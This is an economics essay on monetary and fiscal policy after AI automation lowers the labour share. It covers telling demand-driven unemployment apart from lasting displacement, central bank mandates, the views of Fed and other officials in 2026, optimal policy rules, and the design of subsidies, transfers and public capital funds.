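Central banks could keep their present goals after a large fall in the labour share. They would have to judge whether unemployment comes from weak demand or from AI replacing workers, since lower interest rates help much more with weak demand. Making up for a large and lasting loss of wages is a job for governments. Some ways of doing it would make rate cuts more effective, and others less.

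### Weak demand or lasting displacement?

Suppose unemployment rises from 4 to 7 per cent. Two of the three extra points are accountants and programmers whose work AI now does. The other point is waiters and shop assistants who lost their jobs because the accountants and programmers spend less. A rate cut can bring back enough customers for the waiters and shop assistants to be rehired. If the central bank keeps cutting to get unemployment back to 4 per cent, the further cuts will mostly raise prices. In Brault and colleagues' model, reducing unemployment by each of those last two points would add about 2 percentage points to inflation. But if the bank assumes that all three points are permanent, it will leave the waiters and shop assistants out of work when it could have helped them with little extra inflation.

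Barr warned in February that policymakers might find it hard to tell the two kinds of unemployment apart in real time, and that some parts of the labour market could change for good while others did not. Several kinds of data would help:

| | Weak demand | Lasting displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Where jobs disappear | In most occupations, especially in industries sensitive to interest rates | In occupations AI can do, across many industries |
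| Firms' sales | Fall | Hold up |
| Output per hour | Often falls at first, because firms keep staff they do not need | Rises |
| Vacancies | Fall almost everywhere | Stay high in jobs AI cannot do |
| Inflation | Falls | May stay the same or rise |

None of this evidence is decisive on its own. Output per hour can also rise in a recession if firms lay off their least productive staff. Lenzu points out that AI makes it easier to apply for jobs, so employers may have to sort through many more applications. Vacancies and unemployment could then both be high even if the unemployed had the right skills.

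Job creation can mislead too, because a low figure does not necessarily mean weak demand. According to Barr, it was close to zero in the United States in 2025, but the labour force hardly grew either, and unemployment was near most estimates of its long-run level. Firms can also replace people without firing anyone. The Next Web's *AI’s hopes and fears take over the world’s big central-bank gathering* (2026) describes a New York Fed survey in which firms were cutting back on hiring rather than planning mass layoffs. If firms adjust this way, graduates would take longer to find work well before layoffs increased.

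The most useful comparison is probably Moder and Pommer's, between occupations in the same industry that differ in how easily AI can replace people. Weak demand should reduce employment in both groups, while displacement should reduce it mainly in the occupations where AI can replace people more easily.

### What the mandates require

The Federal Reserve has to pursue maximum employment as well as stable prices. The European Central Bank puts price stability first. So does the Bank of England, which supports the government's aims for growth and employment only as far as price stability allows.

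When demand is weak, inflation usually falls along with employment, so a rate cut suits both central banks that target only inflation and those that also have an employment mandate. The decision is harder when AI causes a lasting loss of jobs. The Fed's employment mandate does not require it to restore the old unemployment rate, because maximum employment means the highest level the economy can sustain without pushing up inflation. But the mandate does give the Fed more reason than an inflation-only central bank to keep rates low for a while and find out how many people can go back to work.

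Cook (2026), in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, said that higher unemployment during a productivity boom might not mean that the economy had spare capacity. Lower rates might then reduce unemployment only by raising inflation, and the Fed would have to choose between lower unemployment and lower inflation. Warsh (2026), in *In Our Time*, his August speech at Jackson Hole, denied that the Fed's two goals conflict over the medium term. Cook's concern seems better founded in this case, because automation can raise inflation and unemployment together in the models of Fornaro and Wolf and of Brault and colleagues.

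Under a price-stability mandate, stable prices come first, but the central bank still has to work out why people are unemployed. If each extra point of unemployment lowers inflation by only 0.25 points, as in the earlier robot example, two points of avoidable unemployment would lower inflation by half a point, which a rise in energy prices could easily hide.

### Where policymakers stood in 2026

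Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, has been the most optimistic. According to FedScoop, he told members of Congress that AI would bring more work and higher pay if it followed the pattern of earlier technologies, though he thought it was probably a bigger change. At Jackson Hole, he mostly asked questions, including whether AI would complement or compete with workers, and how much of the gain would go to the owners of scarce assets such as AI labs, chipmakers and energy producers. With unemployment at 4.1 per cent and inflation at 3.7 per cent, he said the Fed should concentrate on prices.

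In November Warsh spent more time on the risks, including widespread job losses and a fall in share prices. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) noted that he did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues blamed data centres for worsening it and had signalled support for further rate rises. Smartphone prices had just risen at their fastest pace on record.

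The Fed's Lisa Cook expects AI to lower inflation modestly within a few years, but too late to offset the pressure on prices in 2026. She argued in a September speech that the Fed should not fight higher prices for chips and computers, which should ease as supply catches up (quoted in Irwin, 2026, *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*). She was more worried about data centres driving up the cost of construction, labour and energy for everyone else. Companies had announced about $1.5 trillion of data-centre investment by the spring (Axios, 2026, *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits*).

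Barr concluded that the AI boom was unlikely to be a reason for lowering rates. Rugaber reports that Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said in November that permanently faster productivity growth could raise interest rates even if inflation declined. This is compatible with Warsh's claim that AI will lower inflation. If R* rose from 1 to 2 per cent and inflation were at its target, the neutral policy rate would be 4 per cent instead of 3. The disagreement is about whether the fall in inflation or the rise in R* will be larger, and which will come first.

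Warsh's position resembles that of Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed during the internet boom of the late 1990s. Lenzu says Greenspan was right to resist calls to raise rates sharply, since unemployment fell well below most estimates of its sustainable level without lasting inflation. But share prices still crashed in 2000–01. Inflation was also much lower in the late 1990s than in 2026, so a mistake now would do more harm.

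In July, Warsh shared a panel at Sintra, Portugal, with Christine Lagarde of the European Central Bank, Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England and Tiff Macklem of the Bank of Canada. Most policymakers there thought it would be risky to cut rates in anticipation of productivity gains, according to The Next Web. Lagarde acknowledged that Europe was behind on AI investment and had few of the leading companies. Macklem worried that AI could succeed and still cause a crash. He recalled that the internet turned out better than anyone had imagined, yet there was still a dotcom bubble, according to Reuters' *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026).

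Two officials have connected these questions to the distribution of income. Cook said that the neutral rate could fall if well-off consumers received a larger share of income. Lane argued that if AI mainly benefits the owners of capital, demand may grow less, which would hold down inflation. Both remarks concern the appropriate level of interest rates, not how much a given rate change would affect spending.

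Warsh has set up a task force that is due to make recommendations on AI by the end of 2026. Its leaders are the investor Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and the economist Charles Jones. Warsh has asked, among other things, whether the gains from AI will go to workers, to consumers through lower prices or to owners of capital, according to EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026).

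### Keeping the goals and recalibrating the framework

Lenzu sees no reason for central banks to change their objectives because of AI, but thinks they will have to change how they interpret the economy. Because AI could change the slope of the Phillips curve, Lenzu recommends paying more attention to firms' costs and pricing, and relying less on past relationships between inflation and output.

It would be sensible for central banks to rely less on the labour share and wage growth when they assess inflation. The labour share is a misleading measure of costs when firms automate, and Warsh says wage growth has not predicted inflation reliably for a very long time. The change would be hard to put into practice because central banks would need better data on what firms pay for computing power, energy and specialist staff.

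AI could also change how quickly monetary policy takes effect. Firms that use AI to set prices may react to a rate change within days, while reorganising a business around AI can take years. Lenzu expects some effects of monetary policy to arrive sooner and others later, so rules based on past delays would repeatedly err in the same direction.

The main danger in Lenzu's account is a period of rising costs and fragile asset prices. Adopting AI can make a firm less efficient at first, which raises its costs, while its share price already reflects the gains it hopes to make later. The central bank may then set off a crash if it raises rates to control inflation, but cutting them to support share prices adds to inflation.

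Lenzu thinks the United States is already in a similar position. The largest AI investors have begun to spend more on equipment and buildings than their operations bring in. By late 2025 they had agreed to about $500 billion of future leases that will not appear on their balance sheets until the data centres open. In February 2026 a research firm published a fictional scenario of mass unemployment caused by AI, and the Dow Jones share index fell by more than 800 points in one day. News of large AI-related job cuts at the payments company Block added to the fall.

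Lenzu proposes using interest rates to control inflation and macroprudential rules, which limit risky lending and borrowing, to protect financial stability. This is difficult because much of the lending to AI projects comes from private credit funds and other lenders that regulators supervise less closely than banks.

### Could low rates delay the adjustment?

Brault and colleagues worry that a central bank that cuts interest rates far enough to save every job could keep people in jobs that AI will soon do anyway. An accountant who stays for three more years has to retrain when she is older, and her employer has less reason to change how it works.

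This is a good argument against cutting rates until the accountants in the earlier example have their old jobs back, but a much weaker one against helping the waiters, whose jobs AI has not taken. The accountants also need other employers to be hiring when they look for new work. Barr cites research showing that people who start their careers in a weak labour market can earn less for a long time.

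Helping workers move between sectors could achieve more than high or low interest rates. In Brault and colleagues' model, automation leaves two sectors suited to different interest rates, and letting workers move freely between them closes about two-thirds of the gap between those rates. Cook and Barr both favour education and training, though Barr admits that the results of past efforts to help displaced workers are not encouraging.

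### The best rule when households differ

A central bank's best rule doesn't necessarily change when interest rates work through different channels. In *Optimal Policy Rules in HANK*, Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf prove that a central bank that cares only about inflation and output should follow the same rule in HANK as in RANK.

A simplified example with one period shows why. The central bank wants to make

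π² + w × y²

as small as possible, where π is inflation minus its target, y is the percentage gap between output and potential, and w is the weight on output. The Phillips curve limits its choices to π = κy + u, where κ is the slope and u is a rise in costs, such as dearer energy. The best choice satisfies

y = −(κ / w) × π.

If inflation is above target, the bank should hold output below potential by an amount that depends on κ and w. MPCs and the ownership of capital do not appear in this rule, but they affect how far the bank has to move interest rates to get output there. The result assumes that rates can move as far as necessary, which is not true at the lower bound, and that differences between households leave the Phillips curve unchanged.

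AI could still change the slope. The next table shows the best response to a cost increase that would otherwise raise inflation by one point, using w = 1 and the slopes from the section on inflation. As in the simple multiplier calculation, a one-point rate rise lowers output by 1 per cent before AI and by 0.85 per cent after it.

| | Slope | Inflation above target (points) | Output below potential | Rate rise needed (points) |
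|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital scarce, before AI | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.46% | 0.46 |
| Capital scarce, after AI | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.46% | 0.54 |
| Cost of capital steady, before AI | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.44% | 0.44 |
| Cost of capital steady, after AI | 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.34% | 0.41 |

If computing power is scarce, the same loss of output reduces inflation much more than before. If it is plentiful, reducing inflation requires a larger loss of output, so the central bank should accept more inflation. Its decisions therefore depend more on the slope of the Phillips curve than on marginal propensities to consume (MPCs). If it misjudged MPCs, it would move interest rates by the wrong amount at first, but it could correct this once it saw how output responded.

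The rule changes if the central bank also wants to limit inequality, because it then has to consider who gains from a rate change. McKay and Wolf find that this makes little difference to the best policy in their model, where rate changes affect the consumption of rich and poor households fairly evenly. That might no longer be true after a large fall in the labour share. The central bank would then cut less if a rate cut mainly raised profits and share prices, and more if it mainly saved the jobs of low-paid workers.

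Interest rate cuts are too weak and too temporary to offset the fall in wages. A cut might raise total wages by about 1 per cent for a few years, whereas in the reference case, where output is unchanged, they fall permanently by a third.

### Which government policies would strengthen rate cuts?

Barr expects that if AI replaces much of the workforce, society would have to rethink its safety net so that the gains do not go to a small group of capital owners. The design of that safety net would also affect monetary policy. The next table shows who receives an extra 100 of income when the labour share is 40 per cent, assuming workers spend 60 per cent of any extra income and owners spend 5 per cent. A one-third tax on capital income funds the four subsidy and benefit schemes.

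| Policy | Workers receive | Owners receive | Government keeps | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 0 | 1.37 |
| Fixed cash payment | 40 | 40 | 20 | 1.35 |
| Cash payment that varies with tax revenue | 60 | 40 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Wage subsidy worth half of what employers pay | 60 | 40 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Benefit that falls by 50p for each extra pound earned | 20 | 40 | 40 | 1.16 |
| Workers own a third of capital and receive all its profits at once | 60 | 40 | 0 | 1.61 |

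A fixed cash payment raises workers' spending every year, but the payment does not rise when a rate cut boosts the economy, so it leaves the multiplier about as low as before. A benefit that falls as people earn more weakens rate cuts considerably. In a recession, though, pay falls and the benefit rises, which protects spending and would leave the central bank with less to do.

### Employment subsidies and lower labour taxes

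Fornaro and Wolf discuss employment subsidies and labour tax cuts as ways to support workers during automation. A subsidy lets a firm pay less for an employee than the employee receives. In their example, the total real wages that firms can pay at full employment initially fall from 60 to 57.3. A subsidy of 4.5 per cent of pay would cover the difference and cost 2.7 per cent of national income.

Their price equation implies that if nominal wages stayed fixed and firms could not add capital, employment would have to fall by about 10 per cent to keep prices stable without the subsidy. The workers affected would lose pay worth about 6 per cent of national income, more than twice the cost of the subsidy. The government could end the scheme once firms had built the new capital and could afford higher wages.

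Subsidies help restore the employment channel because they encourage firms to expand by hiring people instead of buying computing power. The main objection is that most of the money pays for jobs that would exist anyway. A permanent subsidy could also prevent automation that would eventually raise wages. In the reference case with unchanged output, filling the gap in wages would cost 20 per cent of national income every year.

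Cutting the taxes that employers pay on wages works in the same way. Cutting the taxes that employees pay raises their spending but does not make them cheaper to hire, unless they accept lower wages. Governments can also cut only a limited amount of tax. In the earlier budget example with unchanged output, abolishing taxes on wages would return at most 14 of the 20 that workers lost and reduce government revenue from 26 to 12.

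### Cash transfers

Cash payments do not depend on interest rates, so they are most useful when the central bank has no room left to cut. With the MPCs in the table, borrowing 1.2 per cent of national income and giving it to workers would raise output by about 1 per cent. If workers spent only 25 per cent of the money, the government would need to pay out about 3.5 per cent of national income for the same effect. Legislatures can take months to agree on payments, but they could pass rules in advance that start them automatically when unemployment rises by a certain amount.

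A lasting transfer from capital owners to workers would give the central bank more room to cut interest rates. In Fornaro and Wolf's long-run equations, taxing capital income to move 10 per cent of national income to workers raises R* by roughly 0.7 percentage points in the reference case. The main objection is that the tax would reduce investment. Firms would hold about a fifth less capital than without the tax, though still about 30 per cent more than before AI. The equations hold output fixed, but in practice a smaller capital stock would lower it.

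If the government misjudged the cause of unemployment, payments financed by borrowing could raise inflation just as unnecessary rate cuts would. The summer of 2026 would have been a bad time for such payments because American inflation was 3.7 per cent and unemployment was low.

### Wider ownership of capital

If capital were more widely owned, more of the effect of a rate cut could reach workers through dividends and share prices. But buying a third of all capital in the reference case would cost about one year's national income, by the earlier formula for wealth. A public fund that received 2 per cent of national income each year and earned a 5.5 per cent return would need about 24 years to buy that much, if output and asset prices stayed the same.

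The fund would also pay out less than workers had lost. A third of capital income is 20, but with depreciation of 15 per cent a year, firms would have to spend nearly 15 of that on replacing equipment, leaving only about 5 for dividends. Rate cuts could still become more effective. Equipment does not necessarily wear out faster when sales rise, so most of the extra profit could go to shareholders. The multiplier in the table assumes that companies pay out this profit at once, but many would not.

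The main objection to workers owning shares is that in a crash they could lose their jobs and part of their savings at the same time, and those who needed money might have to sell when prices were lowest. A public fund that paid everyone the same steady dividend would protect them better, but the dividend would not rise after a rate cut, so the fund would do little to strengthen monetary policy.
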